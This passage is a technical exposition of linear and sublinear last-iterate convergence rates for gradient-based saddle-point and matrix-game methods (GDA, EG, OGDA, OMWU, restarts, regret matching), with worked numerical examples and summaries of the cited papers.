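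Ibrahim and colleagues proved a lower bound of order s_max/s_min for bilinear problems. According to Kovalev and colleagues, Azizian and others matched this bound in 2020 with a better method. Restarting, described below, also matches it.

If B is not invertible, the saddle points form a subspace. Gradient steps never move a point along that subspace, so the distance to it still shrinks linearly, and the smallest nonzero singular value determines the rate.

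### Curvature in one variable

Now let the two variables have terms of their own:

f(x, y) = p(x) + y'Ax − r(y),

where p and r are convex and their gradients have Lipschitz constants L_x and L_y. Suppose r is mu_y-strongly convex but p has no curvature, and might even be linear. Du and Hu (2019), in *Linear Convergence of the Primal-Dual Gradient Method for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems*, proved that simultaneous GDA still converges linearly if A has full column rank, which means that Ax = 0 only for x = 0.

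The coupling passes curvature from y to x. If the maximiser always gave its best response, the minimiser would face the function

P(x) = p(x) + r*(Ax),

where r* is the convex conjugate of r. The conjugate has curvature at least 1/L_y, so P has curvature at least s_min²/L_y. For f = 0.1·xy − y²/2, for example, the best response is y = 0.1x and P(x) = 0.005·x², with curvature 0.01. Simultaneous GDA with eta = 1 multiplies the distance to the saddle by 0.9899 per step in the long run, so a thousandfold cut takes about 680 steps. Without the term −y²/2, GDA would spiral outwards.

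GDA updates x using the current y, whereas gradient descent on P would use the best response to x. Du and Hu handle this difference with what they call a "ghost" step, the step that gradient descent on P would have taken from x_t. The ghost step shrinks the distance from x to x* by a factor of 1 − eta_x·s_min²/L_y, where eta_x is the step size for x. The real step differs from the ghost step by at most eta_x·s_max times the distance from y_t to the best response. Each ascent step brings y closer to its best response, which moves only a little because x does. A weighted sum of the two distances, from x_t to x* and from y_t to the best response, therefore shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

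Full column rank is essential for a linear rate. If A is zero, the minimisation problem reduces to minimising p, which is only assumed to be convex, and no gradient method can guarantee an error of ε in fewer than order 1/√ε steps.

Du and Hu's rate is very slow, and Kovalev and colleagues suspect that this is because of the analysis. The table gives the values of the orders they compare, without the factor log(1/ε) and with hidden constants set to 1. All Lipschitz constants are 1, the curved variable has curvature 0.0001, and s_min = 0.1.

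| Method | Analysis | Starting point | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | Du and Hu | any | 10^16 |
| Simultaneous GDA | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | near the solution | 10^8 |
| Alternating GDA | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | near the solution | 10,000 |
| Accelerated primal-dual method | Kovalev and colleagues | any | 1,000 |

Minimising a strongly convex p under linear constraints has the same structure. Here y is the vector of Lagrange multipliers and r is linear, so only x has curvature, and the rank condition applies to the rows of A instead. Any gradient method needs at least order (s_max/s_min)·√(L_x/mu_x) steps. Earlier methods reached this order for equality constraints with an inner loop of Chebyshev iterations, a classical way to solve linear systems faster. Li and Grigas (2026), in *Direct Spectral Acceleration of First-Order Methods for Saddle Point Problems*,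 removed the inner loop and allowed inequality constraints Ax ≤ b.

There are two algorithms, since either p or A can be the bottleneck. One accelerates the x-steps, for when p is worse conditioned. The other accelerates the y-steps, for when A is worse conditioned, because the function maximized over the multipliers y is concave with a guaranteed curvature of only s_min²/L_x. With L_x/mu_x = 100 and s_max/s_min = 1,000, the step count is on the order of 10,000. Without Chebyshev iterations, the method of Kovalev and colleagues takes on the order of (s_max/s_min)² steps, or a million.

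### Curvature in neither variable

Kovalev and colleagues' theorem requires only that every direction of x and every direction of y has either curvature of its own or a coupling to the other player. If A is square and invertible, the coupling alone satisfies this, and p and r can be any smooth convex functions. Their method then needs order

max(s_max·√(L_x·L_y), s_max²)/s_min² · log(1/ε)

steps. They describe it as the first algorithm with a linear rate in this setting.

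In fact an error bound holds here, so EG has a linear rate too, though a slower one. Let z* be a saddle point and d = |z − z*|. Let u and v be the changes in the gradients of p and r between z* and z, so that

F(z) = (u + A'(y − y*), v − A(x − x*)).

In the inner product of F(z) with z − z* the two coupling terms cancel. A convex function whose gradient has Lipschitz constant M satisfies ⟨u, x − x*⟩ ≥ |u|²/M, so with M the larger of L_x and L_y,

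(|u|² + |v|²)/M ≤ ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≤ |F(z)|·d.

The coupling part of F(z) has length at least s_min·d, and it equals F(z) minus (u, v). Therefore

s_min·d ≤ |F(z)| + √(M·|F(z)|·d).

When M ≥ s_min, the inequality implies |F(z)| ≥ s_min²/(4M)·d, because a smaller |F(z)| would make the right side too small.

The previous section's example f = h(x) + xy − h(y), on which GDA with eta = 1/4 diverges from distant starting points, is of this kind. Here M = s_min = 1, and solving the inequality exactly gives |F(z)| ≥ 0.38·|z|. Since L is about 1.62, EG with eta = 1/4 multiplies the squared distance by at most 0.993 per step from any starting point. By this bound, a run from (1000, 0) comes within distance 1 of the saddle in at most about 1,800 steps. Without the coupling term, EG needed 3,996 steps.

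Kovalev and colleagues also treat couplings that are not bilinear. They replace the condition on A with a lower Lipschitz condition, which requires the gradient in x to change by at least a fixed multiple of the distance y moves, and likewise with the roles exchanged. Their method is related to OGDA. The x-step adds the latest change in the x-gradient due to y alone, and the y-step then uses the new x.

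### An error bound for constrained problems

For constrained problems, where the plain gradient norm is a poor measure of error, Wei and colleagues use a condition they call saddle-point metric subregularity, or SP-MS. For some c > 0 and beta ≥ 0, every allowed z that is not a solution must satisfy

max over allowed v ≠ z of ⟨F(z), z − v⟩/|z − v| ≥ c·dist(z, Z*)^(beta + 1).

The left side measures how directly a move from z can go against F without leaving the allowed set. Without constraints, the best direction is −F(z) and the left side is |F(z)|. With constraints, the left side is the tangent residual, so for beta = 0 the condition is an error bound for that residual. Wei and colleagues show that the condition is then equivalent to metric subregularity of the operator that adds to F the outward normals of the allowed set. Metric subregularity is a standard condition in variational analysis.

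For f = xy on the whole plane, |F(z)| = |z|, so SP-MS holds with beta = 0 and c = 1. Matching pennies has the same f, but x and y must lie between −1 and 1, which lowers c to 0.71. At the corner (1, 1), a step against F moves x down and y up, but the boundary blocks the move in y. The residual there is 1 and the distance to the saddle is 1.41, so their ratio is 0.71, and no other point of the square has a smaller ratio.

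### How movement bounds the remaining distance

Wei and colleagues' proof for OGDA builds on Popov's. Popov showed that the distance to the solutions falls whenever the iterates move, but his argument doesn't ensure that they move far. SP-MS ensures this when the iterates are far from the solutions, because the residual must then be large, and a large residual forces a large move.

Let z_t be the main points and z'_t the trial points, and define

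M_t = |z'_t − z_t|² + |z_{t+1} − z'_t|²,
W_t = dist(z_t, Z*)² + |z_t − z'_{t−1}|²/16.

M_t measures the movement in step t, and W_t is the squared distance plus a small correction for the old gradient. For eta up to 1/(8L), a sharper form of Popov's inequality gives

W_{t+1} ≤ W_t − (15/16)·M_t.

To bound M_t from below, use the fact that z_{t+1} is the projection of z_t − eta·F(z'_t). For every allowed v, the defining property of a projection is

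⟨z_{t+1} − z_t + eta·F(z'_t), v − z_{t+1}⟩ ≥ 0.

Rearranging bounds eta·⟨F(z'_t), z_{t+1} − v⟩ by |z_{t+1} − z_t|·|z_{t+1} − v|. Replacing F(z'_t) by F(z_{t+1}) costs at most eta·L·|z'_t − z_{t+1}|·|z_{t+1} − v|, and eta·L is at most 1/8. Dividing by |z_{t+1} − v| then yields

eta·(residual at z_{t+1}) ≤ |z_{t+1} − z_t| + |z'_t − z_{t+1}|/8.

The right side is at most 9/8 times the combined length of the two moves, so M_t is at least (32/81)·eta² times the squared residual. If SP-MS holds with beta = 0, the squared residual is at least c²·dist(z_{t+1}, Z*)². The decrease in W is then at least a fixed fraction of W_{t+1} itself, and W shrinks by a constant factor per step. The theorem for the trial points is

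dist(z'_t, Z*)² ≤ 64·dist(z_1, Z*)²·(1 + k)^(−t), with k = min(16·eta²c²/81, 1/2).

The step size depends only on L. On xy with eta = 1/8, the guaranteed decrease per step is about 0.3%, while OGDA's actual long-run decrease per step is 1.6%.

### Games on polytopes

A polytope is a bounded set with flat sides, such as a square or the set of probability vectors. Wei and colleagues proved that every bilinear game x'Gy in which both players choose from polytopes satisfies SP-MS with beta = 0. Matrix games are a special case, so the last iterate of OGDA converges linearly on every matrix game from any starting point, even when the solution is not unique.

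SP-MS holds for bilinear games over polytopes because the duality gap grows at least linearly with distance from the solutions. The minimiser's worst-case loss at x is the maximum of x'Gy over y. A linear function attains its maximum over a polytope at a corner, so this loss is the largest of finitely many linear functions of x. Such a function is piecewise linear, and away from its lowest region it rises with at least some fixed slope γ > 0, whereas a parabola flattens out near the bottom. The same holds for the maximiser, so the duality gap is at least γ times the distance to the solutions. In a bilinear game the gap equals the maximum of ⟨F(z), z − v⟩ over v, and |z − v| is at most the diameter D of the allowed set, so SP-MS holds with c = γ/D.

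In matching pennies the gap is |x| + |y|, which is at least the distance, so γ = 1. With D = 2.83 this gives c = 0.35, half the value found directly. The harder part of Wei and colleagues' proof is that γ is positive in general. They bound it using only the set of constraints that hold with equality at the nearest solution. There are finitely many such sets, so the smallest of the bounds is still positive. Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm had given a shorter proof for probability vectors in 2008. (The constant can be extremely small, which the next section takes up.)

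Wei and colleagues tested OGDA on a game with many solutions. Each player has five actions, and the minimiser has one optimal strategy while the maximiser has a triangle of them. The distance to the solution set fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as a linear rate requires.

Projecting onto a polytope can take a lot of computation in games with many moves, such as poker, whereas finding a best response is often easy. In *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles*, Chakrabarti, Farina and Kroer (2023) replaced each projection in a relative of OGDA with an approximate one, computed from on the order of log t best responses at step t. The last iterate still converges linearly, up to the error of the approximation. The rate depends on a condition number of the game that they describe as generally hard to evaluate. Their rate without that constant is 1/√T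 and holds only for the best iterate.

### Restarts

Under the error bound alone, EG takes on the order of (L/c)² steps to shrink the distance to the nearest solution by a constant factor, and restarting an anchored version reduces this to order L/c. After t steps of Yoon and Ryu's anchored EG, the gradient norm is at most about 5.2·LD/(t + 1), where D is the distance from the starting point to the nearest solution. By the error bound, the distance is then at most about 5.2·(L/c)·D/(t + 1). For L/c = 100, about 1,410 steps are enough to shrink it by a factor of e. Restarting with the current point as the new anchor shrinks it by another factor of e in the next 1,410 steps. Seven rounds, or about 9,900 steps, cut the distance a thousandfold, whereas plain EG needed 138,000 steps on the bilinear example with the same L/c.

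Restarting does not require knowing c. Since D is at most |F(z_0)|/c, the gradient norm halves within 10.4·L/c steps, so it is enough to restart each time the norm halves.

Restarts have had their largest practical use in linear programming. The Lagrangian of a linear program is bilinear apart from linear terms, and the feasible sets are polyhedral but can be unbounded. *Faster First-Order Primal-Dual Methods for Linear Programming using Restarts and Sharpness* (Applegate, Hinder and colleagues, 2021) uses a property called sharpness, which means that a form of the duality gap grows at least in proportion to the distance from the solutions. One of its methods is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), a relative of alternating GDA in which the y update uses the extrapolated point 2x_{t+1} − x_t.

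On xy, PDHG multiplies the squared distance by 1 − eta² per step in the long run, so it has the same weakness as EG when singular values differ. Applegate and colleagues proved that PDHG without restarts needs at least order kappa²·log(1/ε) steps on some linear programs, where kappa is a condition number of the program. With restarts it needs at most order kappa·log(1/ε), which is optimal for a wide class of primal-dual methods. Each round starts from the average of the previous round, so the output averages only the most recent part of the run. In their experiments, their adaptive restart rule also made EG much better at reaching high accuracy.

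### Problems where the rate is only sublinear

When SP-MS holds only with beta > 0, the residual near a solution is much smaller than the distance, and the proof gives a slower decrease,

W_{t+1} ≤ W_t − constant·W_{t+1}^(beta + 1).

Wei and colleagues deduce that the squared distance falls at least as fast as t^(−1/beta). One of their examples is, after eliminating a redundant coordinate for each player,

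f(x, y) = x⁶ − xy − y⁶, with x and y between 0 and 1,

whose only saddle point is (0, 0). They show that SP-MS holds with beta = 4. At first sight the coupling −xy should give a linear rate, as an invertible coupling does without constraints. But the maximiser's gradient, −x − 6y⁵, is negative, so y falls to its lower limit of 0 and stays there. Then the coupling term vanishes, and only the gradient 6x⁵ still acts on x. At x = 0.1 this gradient is 0.00006. Each halving of x takes about 16 times as many steps in total as the one before, so the distance falls like t^(−1/4). (The theorem guarantees only t^(−1/8), so its exponent is not sharp here.)

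A curved boundary can spoil the linear rate even when f is bilinear. In Wei and colleagues' counterexample both players choose a point (a, b) with

0 ≤ a ≤ 1/2 and a² ≤ b ≤ 1/4,

and the payoff is f(x, y) = x_2·y_1 − x_1·y_2. The unique solution has both players at (0, 0), the bottom of the parabola. If both start at the corner (1/2, 1/4), they make identical moves, and all their points lie on the parabola. At (a, a²) a step against F moves a player by eta·a² to the right and by eta·a downwards. The downward part pushes almost straight into the boundary. After the projection, what is left is a slide of about eta·a² towards the origin.

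The residual is therefore of order a² while the distance is of order a, so no constant c satisfies the error bound with beta = 0. With eta = 1/64, the first coordinate takes about 64,000 steps to reach 0.001 and about 640,000 to reach 0.0001. Wei and colleagues proved that for any eta up to 1/64, the distance after t steps is at least 1/(2(t + 1)), so OGDA does not converge linearly on this problem. In experiments, they replaced a² with the fourth, sixth and eighth powers of a, and convergence was sublinear each time.

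### A linear rate implies an error bound

For EG the implication also runs the other way. Suppose first that there are no constraints and that every EG step, from every point, shrinks the distance to the solutions by at least a factor q < 1. The trial point lies at distance eta·|F(z_t)| from z_t, so by the Lipschitz condition |F(z'_t)| is at most (1 + eta·L)·|F(z_t)|, and the step has length at most eta(1 + eta·L)·|F(z_t)|. By the triangle inequality,

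dist(z_t, Z*) ≤ |z_{t+1} − z_t| + dist(z_{t+1}, Z*) ≤ eta(1 + eta·L)·|F(z_t)| + q·dist(z_t, Z*),

and therefore

dist(z_t, Z*) ≤ eta(1 + eta·L)/(1 − q)·|F(z_t)|.

This is an error bound with c = (1 − q)/(eta(1 + eta·L)). In words, a method that takes short steps cannot cover a fixed fraction of a long distance. On xy with eta = 0.5, q is 0.901 and the formula gives c = 0.13, while the true value is 1. The argument therefore proves that an error bound exists but estimates c poorly.

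The same argument works with constraints. Projection never increases distances, so a projected EG step has length at most eta(1 + eta·L) times the tangent residual, and the argument gives SP-MS with beta = 0. In the parabola example, the ratio of residual to distance goes to zero, so EG has no fixed factor q there either, for any step size up to 1/L.

A linear rate in the usual sense, C·q^t times the initial distance, allows single steps to make no progress. The converse, that a linear rate implies an error bound, still holds if C and q are the same for all starting points. If T is large enough that C·q^T ≤ 1/2, the first T steps of EG cover at least half of the initial distance. The gradient norm never increases along EG, and neither does the tangent residual under constraints, so these steps have total length at most T·eta(1 + eta·L) times the initial residual. The initial distance is therefore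 at most 2T·eta(1 + eta·L) times the initial residual, which is an error bound. A linear rate from only some starting points is not enough. Gradient descent on x_1²/2 + x_2⁴/4 converges linearly from any starting point with x_2 = 0, although no error bound holds near the solution.

*Necessary conditions for linear convergence of iterated expansive, set-valued mappings* (Luke, Teboulle and Thao, 2017) gives a converse of this kind for general iterations z_{t+1} = T(z_t), where T now maps each iterate to the next. If every step shrinks the distance to the fixed points of T by a constant factor, then metric subregularity must hold. For a single-valued T, this means that the distance from z to the fixed points is at most a constant κ times the step length |T(z) − z|. The theorem also covers maps that can increase distances slightly or that allow more than one next point.

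Their main application is alternating projections, which look for a common point of two sets by projecting onto each in turn. For convex sets, they show that a condition of this type is necessary and sufficient for a linear rate. The rate is sublinear, for instance, when the sets are the line b = 0 and the region b ≥ a², which touch only at the origin. One round of projections takes (a, 0) to about (a − 2a³, 0), so after t rounds a is roughly 1/(2√t). If the line crosses the region's boundary at an angle, the rate is linear.

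*Quantitative convergence analysis of iterated expansive, set-valued mappings* (2016) proves the sufficient direction for such iterations. For maps that behave like a proximal point step, its theorem gives a contraction factor of √(1 − 1/κ²) per step for the distance. On f = xy, a proximal point step from z has length eta·|z|/√(1 + eta²), so 1/κ² = eta²/(1 + eta²). The squared factor is then 1/(1 + eta²), exactly the squared contraction factor of the proximal point method on this problem.

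## How slow a linear rate can be in matrix games

OGDA's last iterate converges linearly on every matrix game, because these games satisfy the error bound SP-MS with beta = 0. This guarantees no minimum speed across all games, since the constant in the error bound depends on the payoffs and can be arbitrarily small. Optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU) also has a linear rate, but however many iterations it runs, there is a game with only two actions per player in which its last iterate is still far from equilibrium.

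### Optimistic multiplicative weights update

A player who uses multiplicative weights keeps a positive weight for every action. After each round, the player multiplies the weight of action i by exp(−eta·(loss of action i)) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The last iterate of this plain version fails to converge, as it does for GDA. Optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU) adds Popov's trial point. If g_t is the minimiser's part of F at the trial points of step t, then

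x_{t+1,i} is proportional to x_{t,i}·exp(−eta·g_{t,i}),
x'_{t+1,i} is proportional to x_{t+1,i}·exp(−eta·g_{t,i}),

and the maximiser does the same with the other part of F. From a uniform start, multiplying out these factors shows that

x'_{t,i} is proportional to exp(−eta·(g_{1,i} + ... + g_{t−1,i} + g_{t−1,i})).

The strategy therefore depends on the sum of all past losses, with the latest one counted twice. OMWU needs no projection, and its regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, so it suits large games.

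Wei and colleagues proved a linear rate for OMWU in matrix games with a unique equilibrium z*. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and eta up to 1/8,

KL(z*, z'_t) ≤ C·(1 + k)^(−t).

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of z*_i·ln(z*_i/z'_i) over all actions of both players, which is 0 only at z*. The constants C and k > 0 depend on the payoffs. The proof follows the one for OGDA, with divergences in place of squared distances, but the lower bound on the movement is weaker. Far from z*, the movement is only guaranteed to exceed a constant times the squared divergence, which gives a rate of 1/t. The linear phase starts once the iterates are within a distance of z* that also depends on the game.

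They also compared the two methods, over a range of step sizes, on a random 32 × 32 game with entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and the matrix rescaled to have largest singular value 1. Such a game has a unique equilibrium with probability 1. On a logarithmic scale, every error curve eventually became a straight line. Larger steps made the line steeper until the method diverged, which OMWU did at eta = 11 and above. OGDA converged faster than OMWU.

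### A two-by-two game where OMWU is slow

Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, showed that on some games OMWU does far worse than this experiment suggests. Their game has the payoff table

G = [1/2 + delta, 1/2; 0, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows and delta is a small positive number. The minimiser plays row 1 with probability p, and the maximiser plays column 1 with probability r. The unique equilibrium is

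p* = 1/(1 + delta), r* = 1/(2(1 + delta)),

so for small delta the minimiser almost always plays row 1, while the maximiser mixes nearly evenly. Two differences drive the dynamics:

loss of row 1 minus loss of row 2 = (1 + delta)·r − 1/2,
payoff of column 1 minus payoff of column 2 = (1 + delta)·p − 1.

The difference between the columns can be as low as −1 but never exceeds delta, so the maximiser can move away from column 1 quickly but return to it only slowly.

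With eta = 0.1, delta = 0.01 and uniform starting strategies, column 1's payoff is about 1/2 lower than column 2's, so r falls. A lower r gives row 1 a smaller loss than row 2, so p rises. For small steps OMWU almost conserves the divergence KL(z*, z), so we can use it to estimate how far r falls. At the start the divergence is about ln 2, nearly all of it from the minimiser's strategy. When p reaches p*, all of it comes from the maximiser's strategy, so r(1 − r) ≈ 1/16 and r ≈ 0.07.

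From then on column 1 is the better column, but only by at most 0.01, so the log-odds ln(r/(1 − r)) rise by at most eta·delta = 0.001 per step. Climbing from about −2.6 to about 0 takes roughly 2,600 steps. The duality gap stays below delta during the climb, so the run looks almost finished. Meanwhile, row 1 has the smaller loss at every step, and the sum of past losses increasingly favours it. In one run by Cai and colleagues, p came within e^−50 of 1, and the simulation needed 1,000 digits of precision.

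When r passes r*, row 2 starts to have the lower loss, but its weight stays negligible until row 1's losses have cancelled the advantage that row 1 built up during the climb. That takes about another 2,600 steps, during which r keeps rising. About 5,000 steps into the run, r is about 0.93 and the gap is about 0.43. The iterates then swing back towards their starting point and begin another, slightly smaller cycle.

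The theorem shows that, for every small enough delta and a constant step size eta that is not too large, some iterate after order 1/(eta·delta) steps has a gap above a constant that does not depend on delta. Earlier iterates need not have a large gap, and during the climb the gap is tiny. A bound on the last iterate's gap that depends only on T and the number of actions therefore cannot go to 0 as T grows, because a small enough delta would violate it at some late step. Duplicating the actions extends the result to games with 2n actions per player.

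### Why OGDA recovers quickly

OGDA also raises r slowly in this game. While p = 1, each step raises r by eta·delta/2 = 0.0005, so r needs about 1,000 steps to reach r*. But OGDA projects after every step, which discards any push beyond p = 1. As soon as r passes r*, the loss difference changes sign and p starts to fall, so r overshoots r* by only about 0.01.

The slowness depends more on when a method projects than on whether its updates are additive or multiplicative. Cai and colleagues prove the same slow convergence for an optimistic method that uses OGDA's squared Euclidean regulariser but adds up all past losses and projects only the total. In the example, the unprojected value of p would rise to about 13 during the climb, while the minimiser keeps playing p = 1. The unprojected value has to fall back to 1 before the minimiser's strategy can change. This method and OMWU both belong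 to the family called optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader. Cai and colleagues say these methods lack forgetfulness, because old losses can outweigh recent ones for a long time.

The two methods also differ near the equilibrium, where an OMWU step changes p by about eta·p(1 − p) times the loss difference. Because p*(1 − p*) is about delta, OMWU behaves there like OGDA on ν·xy with a weak coupling ν ≈ √delta/2, while OGDA has ν ≈ 1/2. Each step multiplies the squared distance by about 1 − eta²·delta/4 for OMWU and 1 − eta²/4 for OGDA. The table lists these estimates for eta = 0.1 and delta = 0.01.

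| | OMWU | OGDA |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for r to climb back to r* | 2,600 | 1,000 |
| Highest r after that (r* = 0.495) | 0.93 | 0.505 |
| Duality gap at that point | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Steps near the equilibrium to cut the distance a thousandfold | 550,000 | 5,400 |

OGDA recovers much faster than its linear-rate theorem guarantees. At p = 1 and r = 0 the residual is 0.0071 and the distance to the equilibrium is 0.70, so the constant c in SP-MS is at most about 0.01. With this c, the theorem of Wei and colleagues guarantees a thousandfold cut in distance only after about 90 million steps, while OGDA needs a few thousand. OGDA's last iterate also satisfies a 1/√T bound that holds for all games of a given size. The theorem about the delta game rules out any such bound for OMWU.

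A related pattern appears in poker programs, where regret matching does much worse in practice than regret matching+, a variant that clips accumulated regrets at zero after every round, although the two have similar regret guarantees. Cai and colleagues point out that regret matching corresponds to follow-the-regularised-leader and the clipped variant to projected gradient steps. They conjecture that decreasing step sizes would not help OMWU, because with smaller steps it also takes longer to undo an accumulated advantage. In their experiments, an adaptive step size made the cycles smaller, but each cycle took more steps.

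### OMWU converges in the end

Orabona proved that OMWU's last iterate converges to a saddle point for smooth convex-concave f on probability vectors. The step size must be below 1/(3L), with L measured in a norm suited to probability vectors, and every starting weight must be positive. The theorem does not assume a unique equilibrium, an error bound, or a bilinear f.

This is compatible with the delta game because Orabona fixes the game and lets the number of steps go to infinity, while Cai and colleagues fix the number of steps and then choose a game that is still far from solved at that point. Orabona's theorem gives no rate, so it allows the number of steps needed to get close to a solution to grow without limit as delta shrinks.

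The proof starts from Popov's argument with KL divergence in place of squared distance. As before, the total movement is finite, so the steps shrink to zero. Small steps mean that OGDA's iterates are close to a solution, but in OMWU they can also mean that a good action has almost no weight. If an action has weight 10^−20 and gains 10% per step, the strategy hardly moves for hundreds of steps. The proof must therefore show that the iterates cannot settle at a point z̄ where an action with weight zero is better than the actions in use.

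The new lemma excludes this by contradiction. Near such a z̄, every step multiplies the weights of the neglected actions by at least a factor ρ > 1. When a weight grows by a fixed factor, the iterates move in KL by an amount proportional to that weight. Since the total movement is finite, the sum of the neglected weights over all steps near z̄ is finite too. This sum limits how far the iterates can drift from z̄, so after a sufficiently late visit they stay near z̄ forever and the neglected weights keep growing geometrically. This is impossible because those weights must stay close to zero near z̄.

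Orabona had worked on the problem on and off since 2022 and always got stuck at this point. ChatGPT 5.5 suggested the right approach, but at first even the Pro version failed to carry it out. He then wrote up everything he knew about the problem, including an inequality that compares the iterates with points that need not be saddle points, and asked the Pro version to complete the proof, which it did. He thinks that inequality was critical, and he had included it only because he was exploring unusual directions.

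### How common such games are

The delta game relies on the two entries of its first row being nearly equal, with a difference of only delta. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, asked how often such coincidences remain after a little noise is added. They used smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programs is fast in practice even though it is slow in the worst case. In this analysis, an adversary chooses a payoff table with entries between −1 and 1, and then independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation sigma is added to each entry.

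With high probability over the noise, OGDA and EG reach a gap of ε within

poly(n, m, 1/sigma)·log(1/ε)

steps, where n and m are the numbers of actions and poly stands for some polynomial. In the delta game, suppose the first row's entries are equal before the noise and sigma is 0.05. Their difference then has a standard deviation of 0.07, and it lies within 0.001 of zero only about 1.1% of the time.

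The proof bounds the slope of the duality gap, which is the constant γ in the growth condition behind SP-MS. Three properties of the game keep it away from zero:

- Every action that the equilibrium uses has a probability that is not too small.
- Every unused action is worse than the used ones by a clear margin.
- The payoff table restricted to the used actions, after eliminating one redundant variable per player, is far from singular.

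In the delta game the probability of row 2 is about delta, which violates the first property. Anagnostides and Sandholm also give a 3 × 3 example, the diagonal matrix with entries g, 2g and 1 for a small g > 0. If the minimiser plays the first action and the maximiser the third, the gap is g, but the distance to the equilibrium is close to 1 or more.

Their analysis also implies a bound for games without noise. Suppose that no change of size up to s in the payoff table alters which actions the equilibrium uses or makes the game degenerate. Then the number of steps is polynomial in n, m and 1/s, times log(1/ε). A user who knows the payoffs only to within s has little reason to care about equilibria that fail this test.

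Anagnostides and Sandholm improved the earlier bound for OMWU, but the new bound is still larger than any polynomial. They attribute this to the worst-case analysis by Wei and colleagues, which gives an exponential bound at best for every game. Whether OMWU is slow on typical games is therefore an open question. The noise model assumes that all payoff entries vary independently, but in games such as poker one rule fixes many entries.

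### Playing the running average

The averaged iterate of OMWU has a gap of order log d/T, where d is the larger number of actions, and this bound holds for every game. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, turn it into a guarantee for the last iterate with a simple device. Each player runs OMWU privately but plays the running average

x̄_t = (x_1 + ... + x_t)/t

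of its private strategies. The difficulty is that OMWU needs the loss vector u_t against the opponent's private strategy y_t, and the player observes only the loss vector ū_t against the opponent's average. In a matrix game losses are linear in the opponent's strategy, so ū_t is the average of u_1, ..., u_t. The player can therefore recover the missing vector,

u_t = t·ū_t − (u_1 + ... + u_{t−1}),

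and pass it to OMWU. The private run is then identical to an ordinary OMWU run, and the strategy that a player actually uses at step t is the average of that run.

For two players with payoffs between 0 and 1 and eta = 1/2, neither can gain more than 2(ln d_1 + ln d_2)/T by deviating after T steps, where d_1 and d_2 are the numbers of actions. With two actions each, this is 2.8/T. After 5,000 steps on the delta game, the gain is at most 0.0006, while ordinary OMWU with eta = 0.1 has a gap of about 0.43. The bound holds at every step without fixing T in advance. This is a stronger guarantee than one gets by running any method for T − 1 steps and switching to the average at step T, which ensures a good strategy only at that step.

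The method relies on linearity, so if f is only convex-concave, the formula for u_t fails and OGDA or EG is safer. Recovering u_t also multiplies any error in ū_t by t, which makes the method harder to use when the players observe only their own payoffs. The formula is valid only if both players follow the scheme, so Cai and colleagues propose that a player whose regret grows too large switch to a standard method with √T regret.

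### Regret matching and best-response look-ahead

Regret matching+ and an optimistic version of it can fail to converge on a 3 × 3 game. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) studies IREG-PRM+, a newer variant that adds an EG-style trial step and needs no step size. The player stores a vector of accumulated regrets, one for each action, and plays actions in proportion to them. New losses matter less when this vector is long, so the inverse of its length acts as the step size. Li and Huang prove that the length grows to a finite limit, so the effective step size settles at a positive value. The last iterate then converges to a single equilibrium in every matrix game, even if the game has many equilibria.

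They also derive a linear rate near a unique equilibrium. Let B be the payoff table restricted to the actions that the equilibrium uses, minus the value of the game in every entry. In the long run, each step multiplies the distance by the largest value of

√(1 − s² + s⁴), where s is the limiting step size times a nonzero singular value of B,

provided that s is below 1 for all of them. This is exactly the factor of EG on xy, with s in place of eta. In the delta game B has only one nonzero singular value, about 0.71 for every small delta, so a small delta slows this local phase only if it also lowers the limiting step size. The theorem does not limit the number of steps before the local phase starts.

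Li and Huang tested the formula on 216 random games. They could determine the limit numerically in 184 of them, and all 184 limits met the condition on s. The median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.000. They also constructed games in which a perfectly symmetric run converges to a limit that violates the condition. After small random perturbations, all 240 runs left that limit and ended at one that satisfied the condition.

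*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a different variant of multiplicative weights. The trial step uses a large step size, so the trial point is close to a best response to the opponent's current strategy. The actual step uses a small step size and the losses at the trial point.

The delta game shows why this prevents a large advantage from building up. Take eta = 0.1, delta = 0.01 and an exact best response as the trial point. While p is below p*, the maximiser's best response is column 2, against which row 1's loss is 1/2 lower than row 2's. The log-odds of p rise by 0.05 per step and reach their equilibrium value of 4.6 after 92 steps. If p then exceeds p*, the best response switches to column 1, row 2's loss becomes lower by 0.51, and the next step brings p back below p*. The same switching keeps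 r close to r* from the start. After about 100 steps the gap is below 0.001, whereas r in OGDA is still near the beginning of its 1,000-step climb.

With exact best responses the iterates would keep switching around the equilibrium, so a long trial step alone does not guarantee exact convergence. Fasoulakis and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks geometrically until it reaches a level that depends on eta. If the equilibrium is unique and eta is small enough, the geometric decrease continues to the equilibrium. In their experiments the method matched OGDA and sometimes beat it. They also show that it lacks the regret guarantee of OMWU, so a player who uses it has less protection against an arbitrary opponent. Both rates depend on the payoffs, and they list as open whether any method has a geometric rate on matrix games that depends only on the number of actions.

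## Adding a regulariser to gain a linear rate, and the bias it brings

The linear rates for matrix games depend on constants that come from the payoffs and can be tiny. With a regulariser, the user sets the rate. Choose a weight mu > 0 and a centre a = (a_x, a_y), add (mu/2)·|x − a_x|² to f and subtract (mu/2)·|y − a_y|². The operator becomes

F_mu(z) = F(z) + mu·(z − a).

The regularised operator is strongly monotone with constant mu for every convex-concave f, so the last iterates of GDA, EG and OGDA converge linearly. However, they converge to the saddle point of the regularised problem, which solves the original problem only if the centre was already a solution.

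For example, f(x, y) = (x − 1)(y − 1) has its saddle at (1, 1). With the centre at the origin and mu = 0.1, the regularised saddle satisfies

y − 1 + 0.1·x = 0 and x − 1 − 0.1·y = 0,

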